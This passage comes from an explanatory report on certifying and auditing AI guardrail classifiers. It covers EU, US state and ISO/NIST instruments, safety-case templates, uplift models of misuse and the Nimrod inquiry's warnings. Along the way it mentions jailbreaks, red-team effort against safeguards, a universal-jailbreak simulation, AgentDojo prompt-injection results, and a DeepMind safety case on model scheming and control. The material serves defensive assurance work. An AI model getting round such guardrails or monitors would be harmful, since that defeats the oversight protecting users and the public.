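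The more a provider relies on a safeguard, the more thorough these evaluations have to be. For example, a provider would need strong evidence about a guardrail if its model could give serious help with a biological weapon and the provider considered the model acceptable only because the guardrail blocks such requests. Weaker evidence would be enough if the model lacked the knowledge to help anyone. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

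The Code sets no miss rate. Providers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them, but Martino Lena objects that they also have wide discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. She gives the example of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done the tasks. This was a cautious choice and OpenAI disclosed it, but the company's report did not distinguish it from a purely technical decision.

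Guardrail tests involve similar choices, such as whether to count a miss when the main model refuses a harmful request that the guardrail let through. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare and challenge them. She thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. Her list would help an assessor find the weak points in a developer's case, but someone would still have to decide what miss rate is tolerable.

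### The missing harmonised standards

The EU intends harmonised standards to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for high-risk AI. They missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of standards was a main argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

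prEN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft to reach public comment, in October 2025. At that time, CEN and CENELEC were aiming to finish the standards by the end of 2026. The standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity matter more for a guardrail, since quality management is mostly about how the company works. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and following a draft gives a provider no legal presumption of conformity. If a supplier claims to meet a harmonised standard, the buyer can check whether its reference appears in the Official Journal.

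### ISO and IEC standards

International standards from ISO and IEC are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Companies use ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, to certify their AI management systems. Biometric Update therefore treats a certificate as evidence about governance and classes performance tests separately.

ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, is less well known but more directly relevant. It describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers, using the same counts of correct and incorrect verdicts as the table for the example guardrail. It doesn't set a pass mark, but a developer can cite it to show that the measurements follow an accepted method.

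ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, from 2025, gives an overview of how to apply software-testing standards to AI. Another part of the series, on red teaming, was still in development that year. Until ISO publishes it, an assessor who reads that a guardrail "passed red teaming" cannot assume the testers followed it, so the assessor has to ask who attacked the guardrail, for how long and with what access.

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical failure targets, but its authors did not write it for trained classifiers. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, discusses how AI fits in. It divides AI technology into three classes:

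- Engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards in full.
- Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify other methods that would give the necessary assurance.
- No known set of methods is sufficient.

A guardrail built on a neural network probably does not belong in the first class, because nobody can check its parameters one by one as an engineer can check the logic of an emergency stop. Whether it belongs in the second depends on how much assurance its use requires. TR 5469 is a technical report with no requirements, so nobody can certify a guardrail against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has a part for requirements but was still a draft in 2025.

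### NIST guidance

The US standards institute NIST publishes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) deals mainly with how an organisation finds and manages risks. More recent documents deal with evaluation. In March 2025 NIST published AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which a developer can use to check that a red team has not overlooked a whole class of attacks. In January 2026 it published AI 800-2, a draft on good practice for automated benchmark tests of language models.

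NIST's AI 800-3 (February 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions the benchmark represents. If the example guardrail misses 2 of 400 test conversations, its miss rate on those 400 is exactly 0.5%, but its miss rate on the harmful conversations it will meet in service is uncertain. A safety case needs the in-service rate. NIST offers methods for estimating such a rate but does not set a maximum acceptable one.

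### Compulsory audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year. From 2028, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A company that fails to have the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

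These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls.

The audit covers a guardrail only indirectly, through the company's framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the Senate sent to the House, requires the framework to describe the company's safeguards and its use of third parties to assess how well those safeguards work. If the framework includes a guardrail, the auditor can check whether the company ran and tested it as promised. A company that promises only quarterly tests complies even if every test shows a 20% miss rate.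 If the company promises a miss rate of at most 1%, the auditor has to report the same results as a deviation.

A precise framework therefore makes the audit more informative but gives the company more ways to fail, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the number out. But the Senate's version forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised a 1% miss rate while its own tests showed 20% could break that rule.

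The same version gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted documents, and requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. The public gets a summary and a redacted report. The company may remove details that would help attackers, which might well include a guardrail's test results.

### California's registered auditors

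California regulates AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. The first, AB 1405, allows only registered auditors to offer or conduct "covered AI audits" from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), these are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are necessary to comply with state law.

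A guardrail could be one of those controls. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which may name the guardrail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government checks their claims. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

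AB 1405's rules for audit reports would help an assessor, though it sets no error rate or sample size. Auditors must give their results and the documents behind them, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. They must also list anything in scope that they did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or in their access. An auditor who read the guardrail's test report but could not run the classifier would have to disclose that gap in access.

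The second law, SB 813, creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no performance limit, so any numerical limits will have to come from the verifiers, the developers or later state criteria. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the company's audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

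Earlier versions of SB 813 went further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under one version a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Another, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard". On 24 August, legislators removed the plan for the state to write such standards.

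The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill after that change. It objected that verifiers would not need minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. The Alliance would rather companies used risk management programmes and impact assessments, which would spare its members outside audits. Its criticism is still fair, because two verifiers with the same official status could test the same guardrail on different data and reach opposite conclusions.

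In an executive order of 18 September, Newsom also moved the state's deadline for publishing its criteria for verifiers from January 2028 to 1 May 2027, according to Mondaq. The order brings forward the deadline for the auditor registry too, but Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026 asks AI companies to monitor risks, set up their own controls and have outsiders judge whether those controls work (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). For a guardrail, whether it works is a better question than whether the company followed its own framework, because it is hard to say that a guardrail works if it misses 20% of harmful conversations.

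However, the accord does not define who may perform the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two companies could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do so. She also describes how an accurate report can mislead customers when an evaluator agrees to examine only a few controls and finds them sound, and customers take the result as approval of the whole system.

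### What private schemes test

BSI, the British standards organisation, announced three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026. One prepares providers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act and has little relevance to guardrails. BSI is still seeking the official designation it needs to issue the formal certification.

The second scheme tests finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots. Because BSI tests the whole application, the results reflect the customer's data, instructions and guardrails. The tests can measure correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. The customer receives an independent evaluation that covers strengths and areas for improvement. Of these measures, toxicity is the closest to a guardrail's job. But a chatbot may produce little toxic text because of the guardrail, the main model's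 training or easy test questions. To measure what the guardrail contributes, a tester would have to log its verdicts separately.

The third assesses how well a developer identifies and manages the risks of one product, model or module, so a guardrail vendor could apply for its classifier alone. Successful applicants receive a certificate and BSI's Mark of Trust. BSI bases this assessment on NIST's framework and on ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, so it does not certify an error rate.

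AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while an auditor such as Schellman collects evidence about the company's controls. In its announcement, Schellman (2026) describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, with new tests every quarter, and claims that this testing "validates product guardrails". Of the private schemes here, AIUC-1 comes closest to providing the evidence about attackers that a guardrail's safety case needs.

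An assessor cannot calculate a miss rate from the number of scenarios alone. They would also need to know how many scenarios belonged to each attack class, how many attacks succeeded, what result counted as a pass, and whether the guardrail or another safeguard stopped the rest. Quarterly testing can also leave a problem undetected for months. If an update raised the example guardrail's miss rate from 1% to 5% the day after a test, the guardrail would let through about 450 harmful conversations instead of 90 before the next test 90 days later.

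### Can an auditor be strict with a client?

In most of these arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The policy researcher Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that auditors will therefore compete on speed and cost and apply only the minimum rules. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused its top rating, the bank went to another. The agencies had government certification too, but they lost business at once if they were too strict, while any penalty for a bad rating was years away.

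The usual reply is that a government can license the verifiers, set safety standards in terms of outcomes, and revoke the licence of a verifier whose clients fail to meet them. Scholl attributes this model to Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, and a similar one to Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Supporters expect competition among verifiers to improve tests and lower prices. They also want to separate technical findings from political decisions.

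This reply holds only if the government sets the outcomes. California's agency will be able to withdraw a verifier's status for conflicts of interest, false statements, incompetence or failure to follow appropriate standards. But because the legislature removed the state-written safety standards, the law sets no outcome, such as a maximum miss rate, by which the agency could judge a verifier's clients. Withdrawal also depends on someone noticing the failure, and a lenient verdict could go undetected for a long time because a guardrail's misses are the harmful conversations it did not flag.

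Both California laws and the Senate's version of the Illinois act restrict conflicts of interest. SB 813 and the Illinois text let the developer pay the auditor but forbid making the fee depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own work. None of these rules prevents a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year. Assigning auditors at random would prevent this, but Scholl thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That may be a reasonable trade for a guardrail, because a buyer gains more from an ordinary test applied strictly than from an inventive test applied leniently.

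An auditor that charges a developer no fee can still depend on it for resources. The research organisation METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR did the work with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This does not show that METR was lenient, but few outsiders could afford to repeat the work without OpenAI's help.

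Even a strict auditor can do little if the law requires checks on the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. For a guardrail, the developer and the auditor can limit both this problem and auditor leniency by agreeing on the claim, the number of test cases and the pass mark before testing starts, and publishing them. The auditor then has less room to be lenient about the result, but still has some when choosing and labelling the test conversations.

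### Instruments and the evidence they require

| Instrument | Binding? | Does it reach the guardrail? | Evidence | Limit on error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | As a safety component in some products and infrastructure, or as part of a high-risk system | Tests against thresholds set beforehand; declared accuracy; signed test reports | Provider sets its own |
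| **EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter** | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Yes, as a safeguard for models with systemic risk | Evaluation of safeguards, including under attack; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Provider sets its own criteria |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | No | Only through the company's management system | Policies, risk assessments, records and reviews | None |
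| **ISO/IEC TS 4213** | No | Yes, as a classifier | Performance measured by stated methods | None |
| **ISO/IEC TR 5469** | No, information only | If it performs a safety function | None required | None |
| **NIST AI 800-2 (draft) and 800-3** | No | As methods a tester can adapt | Documented benchmark tests; estimates of statistical uncertainty | None |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, audits from 2028 | If the developer's framework includes it | Annual audit of compliance and internal controls | None |
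| **California AB 1405** | Yes, for auditors | If it is a control needed to comply with state law | Audit results, supporting documents and limitations | None |
| **California SB 813** | No | Depends on the verifier's methods | Verifier's qualifications, metrics and methods | None |
| **White House accord** | No | As one of the developer's controls | Outside assessment of whether controls work | None |
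| **BSI test of language-model applications** | No | As part of the finished application | Independent test results, such as correctness and toxicity | None announced |
| **BSI risk management assessment** | No | Yes, if the vendor submits it as a product or module | Evidence of how the developer manages its risks | None announced |
| **AIUC-1** | No | As part of an AI agent | Adversarial scenarios, quarterly retests and evidence about controls | None announced |

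## Writing the claim and the argument

Since none of these instruments sets a maximum error rate, the developer has to choose one, write it into a claim and defend it. "The guardrail is safe" won't do, because no test result could contradict it. A testable claim has seven parts and can follow this template:

> Version **V** of the guardrail, with its threshold at **T**, misses at most **M** of the conversations in **content class K** under **operating conditions O**. The test results support this limit with **C** confidence, provided the deploying system meets **assumptions of use U**.

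Assumptions of use are conditions that the deploying system must meet for the certified result to apply. The table fills in the template for the example guardrail.

| Part | In the example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Version** | 3.1 | A retrained guardrail inherits the old one's result |
| **Threshold** | 0.62 | The operator raises it to reduce complaints and still quotes the old miss rate |
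| **Maximum miss rate** | 1% | Any result counts as a pass |
| **Content class** | Seriously harmful help, as version 2 of the developer's content policy defines it | The developer and the assessor count different things as misses |
| **Operating conditions** | Text conversations with the assistant's English-speaking users | The operator relies on the English result when it launches in Hindi |
| **Confidence** | 95% | 1 miss in 100 tests looks as convincing as 100 in 10,000 |
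| **Assumptions of use** | Every request and answer passes through the guardrail, and the system blocks the conversation if the guardrail fails to respond | The guardrail passes its test but checks only half of the live traffic |

A second claim in the same form limits the false-block rate to 0.1%. Both claims must hold at the same threshold, or the developer could report the miss rate from a strict setting and the false-block rate from a lenient one.

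The operating conditions matter most when one company builds a system around another's component. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The claim covered only Google's internal use, so it was of limited use to a customer with a different system. The paper recommends that developers supply safety cases for their models as components, and tie test data to an identified configuration so that customers can manage changes. A guardrail vendor's customers need the same kind of safety case and test data.

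### Working back from tolerable harm

The limit on the miss rate should come from the harm the operator can tolerate, not from the best score the guardrail has achieved. Suppose the operator decides that the assistant may give at most one seriously harmful answer a day. Let A be that number, H the number of harmful conversations a day, and q the share of missed requests that the main model goes on to answer. The highest acceptable miss rate is then:

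M = A / (H × q)

With A = 1, H = 100 and q = 1, M is 1%. Setting q to 1 is cautious because it assumes that the main model never refuses. In the Jev experiment, q was 17/22, or 77%. Using that value would raise M to 1.3%, but the operator would then have to recalculate M after every change of model.

The operator may also underestimate H, because harmful conversations that the guardrail misses don't appear in the log of blocked ones. If there were 300 a day, a 1% miss rate would let three through a day, and the limit would have to be 0.33%. The developer can either use a high estimate of H or make "at most 100 harmful conversations a day" an assumption of use.

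Choosing A requires judging the consequences of harmful answers. If one harmful answer in 10,000 led to a serious incident, one answer a day would mean an incident about every 27 years. If one in 100 did, there would be three or four incidents a year. An operator who could tolerate only one harmful answer a year would need a miss rate of about 0.003%. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take more than 100,000 harmful test conversations, even if the guardrail missed none. Such an operator cannot rely on the guardrail alone and needs other safeguards, or a main model that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

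The same method gives a false-block limit of 0.1% if the operator can tolerate 1,000 false blocks a day.

### The six sub-claims

Assurance engineers often draw a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York. Adelard, which makes GSN software, explains that each goal, or claim, is broken into sub-goals until the available evidence can support them directly. The full rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Each element normally has its own shape, but a simple tree needs only the standard letters: G for a goal, C for context, S for the strategy that connects a goal to its sub-goals, and Sn for a "solution", meaning an item of evidence.

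```
G1  The guardrail misses at most 1% of harmful conversations in service
├─ C1  Version 3.1, threshold 0.62, content policy 2, English text
└─ S1  Argue over each way in which the test result could mislead
   ├─ G2  The test data represent use
   │  └─ Sn1  Comparison with a random sample of live conversations
   ├─ G3  The labels are right
   │  └─ Sn2  Second labelling by independent reviewers
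   ├─ G4  The sample supports the rate
   │  └─ Sn3  Test report with a 95% confidence bound below 1%
   ├─ G5  Attackers need at least 40 hours of skilled work
   │  └─ Sn4  Red-team report with hours spent and requests answered
   ├─ G6  Nothing bypasses the guardrail, and the system blocks
   │      the conversation if the guardrail fails to respond
   │  └─ Sn5  Design review, comparison of logs, failure tests
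   └─ G7  Performance persists after release
      └─ Sn6  Monitoring plan, repeat tests, control of changes
```

It is hard to show that the test data represent real use, because nobody has a complete record of what harmful users send. Blocked conversations are easy to collect, but a test set made only from those leaves out everything the guardrail missed. For a fair comparison, people have to review a random sample of all live conversations, both blocked and allowed.

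Wrong labels can add false misses to the count or hide real ones. If reviewers see the guardrail's verdict before they decide, they may copy its mistakes, and those misses won't be counted. The second reviewers should therefore see neither the verdict nor the first label. The sample has to be large enough for the confidence bound, not just the measured rate, to be below 1%.

The sub-claim about attackers belongs in the argument because a few successful attacks can raise the miss rate to its allowed limit. Suppose the guardrail misses 0.5% of ordinary harmful conversations and every one that uses a working attack. The overall miss rate reaches 1% when one harmful conversation in 200 uses the attack, which in the example is one every two days. The 40 hours is a placeholder for whatever effort would keep working attacks that rare.

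Failures to respond have a similar effect. If a guardrail with a 1% miss rate also timed out on 1% of conversations, and the assistant answered anyway, almost 2% of harmful conversations would get through. A vendor who sells the guardrail separately cannot check how the buyer's system handles a timeout, so it has to list as an assumption of use that the assistant will not answer when the guardrail times out. The operator then has to show in its own safety case that this assumption holds, by comparing the guardrail's log with the assistant's, by switching the guardrail off in a test, or, in some systems, by formal proof.

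At the time of certification, a developer cannot yet measure performance after release and can offer only a plan for monitoring it. The plan should state which results would trigger a new test and how soon the operator must act on them.

### AISI's five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published guidance on collecting such evidence. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

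1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks, for instance, becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. List the safeguards. AISI distinguishes those that stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, those that keep attackers from accessing the system at all, and those that maintain the other two over time.
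3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders should either gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new attacks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the requirement, and show the reasoning to relevant third parties for criticism.

These steps fit the example well, but the requirement in the first step comes from the developer's own safety framework, commitments or usage policy, so two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different miss rates. To make safeguards easier to compare, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* proposes that companies report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts.

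### From red-team hours to expected harm

The most complete published example of the method, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical assistant that could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm from the assistant below a threshold, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year.

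The people of concern are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. The safeguards include input and output classifiers, trained refusals, identity checks, account bans, rewards for people who report attacks, and daily updates that patch known weaknesses.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward causing the harm. Red team members then try to get the assistant to answer them, in any order and wording. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

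Bans would keep interrupting the team's work, so the developer only tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

This gives an assessor information that a miss rate cannot. Two guardrails might each miss 1% of a test set, even though an attacker needs an hour to defeat one and several weeks to defeat the other. However, the curves measure all the safeguards together, so a tester might have to repeat the exercise with the other safeguards switched off to certify the guardrail alone.

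The next step is an "uplift model", which converts hours into risk:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, f(t) is the distribution of the time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds.

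Safeguards reduce risk in this model by slowing people down. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) days to evade the safeguards for r requests, the chance of success with the guarded assistant, g, follows from the chance with the unguarded one, u:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 novices a year each spend 90 days on an attempt. Their chance of success is 1% without AI. With the unguarded assistant, it is 2% after 30 days and 6% after 90. A novice who makes three requests a day makes 90 in the first 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 90 requests takes another 60 days, a novice with the guarded assistant needs all 90 days to get as far as they would have in 30 without the safeguards, so their chance of success is 2%. The expected number of successes a year is 0.2 without AI, 1.2 with the unguarded assistant and 0.4 with the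 guarded one. The safeguards therefore cut the added risk from 1.0 successes a year to 0.2.

### Watching the risk after release

The developer keeps running the evaluation after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including attacks shared on social media or sold on black markets, and the developer adds the new results to the uplift model. If the model forecasts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

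Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month was fast enough by simulating the sudden arrival of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any request. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices needed time to use the extra help. They describe the one-month limit as arbitrary, and a real developer would have to derive its own limit from the threat.

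### The weakest premises

Many branches of the argument end in "expert assessment", where experts judge whether the requests are representative, whether the assistant adds serious risk by any other route, and whether the numbers in the uplift model are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that an evaluation built on very cautious assumptions could keep raising false alarms.

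The model uses a fixed annual number of attempts, a, and the simulation keeps it fixed when a new jailbreak appears. A widely shared jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Tripling the attempts would triple the risk, because a multiplies everything else.

Another assumption is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but more slowly. Someone whose requests keep failing may instead give up on the assistant and use a textbook. If evading the safeguards took almost all of the 90 days, the formula would give a chance of success close to zero, below the 1% for a novice with no AI. This would imply that the safeguards made novices less dangerous than they were before the assistant existed. A developer could prevent this by using the chance without AI as the minimum for the estimate with safeguards.

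The case also depends on the developer acting within a month, and the evidence for that is the developer's own policy. Clymer and colleagues suggest practice drills before release, which would be better evidence. They leave open the problem of harms that take a few requests or a few days, because a response that takes weeks would not help against them.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safeguards case as one option. A developer could instead argue that the model lacks the ability to cause serious harm, or that society can withstand the misuse. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar division. An "inability" case is enough while a model lacks dangerous capabilities. After that, the developer needs a "control" case based on the model's safeguards, which is where evidence about a guardrail belongs.

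Developers have published parts of such a case. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable plan for their biology classifiers and decent evidence that the classifiers are robust, but does not treat this as a full, valid safety case.

### How doubt accumulates

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims for the example guardrail. The argument for the main claim holds only if all six are true. The chance that at least one is false can be as high as the sum of the doubts, 6 × 5%, or 30%. If the doubts were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. It could be as low as 5% if all six doubts had the same cause, such as a careless testing firm. The assessor rarely knows how the doubts are related, so 30% is the safe figure.

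This doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that the guardrail misses more than 1%. If a sub-claim is false, the miss rate might still be acceptable, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

The 95% in the claim template covers only sampling error. A developer who reports it as confidence in the whole claim is treating the other five sub-claims as certain. To leave at most 5% doubt overall, the assessor would need more than 99% confidence in each sub-claim on average. More test conversations can reduce sampling error enough for that, but they can't give the same confidence that the test data represent actual use. The developer can compensate by leaving a margin between the confidence bound and the claimed limit. If the test puts the bound at 0.5%, a few wrong labels or a small change in traffic probably won't push the true miss rate above 1%.

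The reasoning itself may also have a gap. For example, all six sub-claims could be true but cover only English conversations, while the main claim covers every language. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes this kind of doubt from doubt about the evidence, and adds a third kind, doubt about outside conditions the developer cannot control.

Putting numbers on an assessor's confidence is controversial. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and predicts that many assessors will settle for a verbal judgement such as "adequate". Another method is to count objections. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means the developer has resolved nine of ten known objections, but the count does not show how serious the unresolved one is.

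### The Nimrod disaster and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in London Review of Books, *Normalisation of Deviance*). Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. The manufacturers wrote the case, and none of the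 staff who flew or maintained the aircraft took part.

He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases. One was that they tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies", in which people argued that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be. He warned that GSN diagrams can have the same effect, because the goal at the top is the conclusion the author wants. He had seen diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that people find false comfort in their complexity.

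A guardrail developer could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake by treating two years without a known incident as proof of safety.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, questioned the use of safety cases in regulation. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises two of her objections. The first is confirmation bias, in that people who write a safety case presuming the system is safe tend to look for support and ignore contrary evidence. The second is that they often try to provide assurance after the fact. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

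Even an honest developer can introduce this bias. Suppose the example guardrail misses 12 of 400 harmful test conversations, or 3%. The developer reviews the 12, decides that nine are too ambiguous to count, and removes them. The miss rate is now 3 in 391, or 0.8%. Each exclusion might be defensible, but nobody looked for ambiguous cases among the 388 that the guardrail caught.

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she had not substantiated this, though he found her reminders about the limits of safety cases useful. The safety researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the premise that developers write safety cases only at the end, but accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that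 safety cases help.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and involving the people who operate the equipment. He also agreed with two York researchers that whoever writes a case should argue that the risks are controlled, and state where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe.

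### Recorded objections and outside challenge

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a revised method for safety cases, partly to counter this bias. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for building the positive argument, then searching systematically for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, and trying to resolve them. Someone must explicitly accept any doubts that remain before the case is complete.

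For the example guardrail, part of the record might look like this:

| Objection | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some test conversations were in the training data | The developer searched for near-copies, removed 14 and recalculated the miss rate | Resolved |
| The developer removed nine misses as ambiguous | Reviewers who could not see the verdicts applied the same rule to all 400 conversations | Resolved |
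| The red team could not use other AI models to write attacks | The developer has scheduled a new exercise | Open; no certificate until complete |
| Users may mix English with other languages | The operator samples live traffic each month | Accepted by the operator's head of safety |

A record like this makes it harder to forget an objection or drop it quietly. An author can still record only the easy ones, so someone else needs to search for objections too. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, that the skills needed to challenge a safety case are too often missing.

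Outside reviewers have found problems in a safety case that more testing of the model would not have revealed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* criticizes the argument itself. DeepMind presented the case as proof of inability, but the case assumed human oversight, so it was arguably a control case.

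Assurance 2.0 also provides for countercases, which are arguments that the main claim is false. The developer of the example guardrail could pay a second team to argue that the miss rate is above 1%, give it the same data, and base its bonus on the number of objections that the assessor upholds.

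## Building and labelling the test set

Two of the example guardrail's six sub-claims, that the test data represent actual use and that the labels are correct, depend directly on the test set. Results on a public benchmark may not show how the guardrail will perform in use, because a guardrail's results on one dataset are often a poor guide to its results on another.

### How results change with the data

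*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B on two sets of actions an AI agent might take. On a curated set of 60 actions, the guardrail flagged 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the harmless actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. On that set, it flagged 54% of the attackers' instructions and blocked 10% of the users' own. The miss rate tripled from 15% to 46%, but the false-block rate barely changed, so an operator who monitored only false blocks would have seen almost no difference.

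AgentDojo supplied only 35 planted instructions, so the 46% figure is rough. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content types covers only some of the ways an agent can break its rules.

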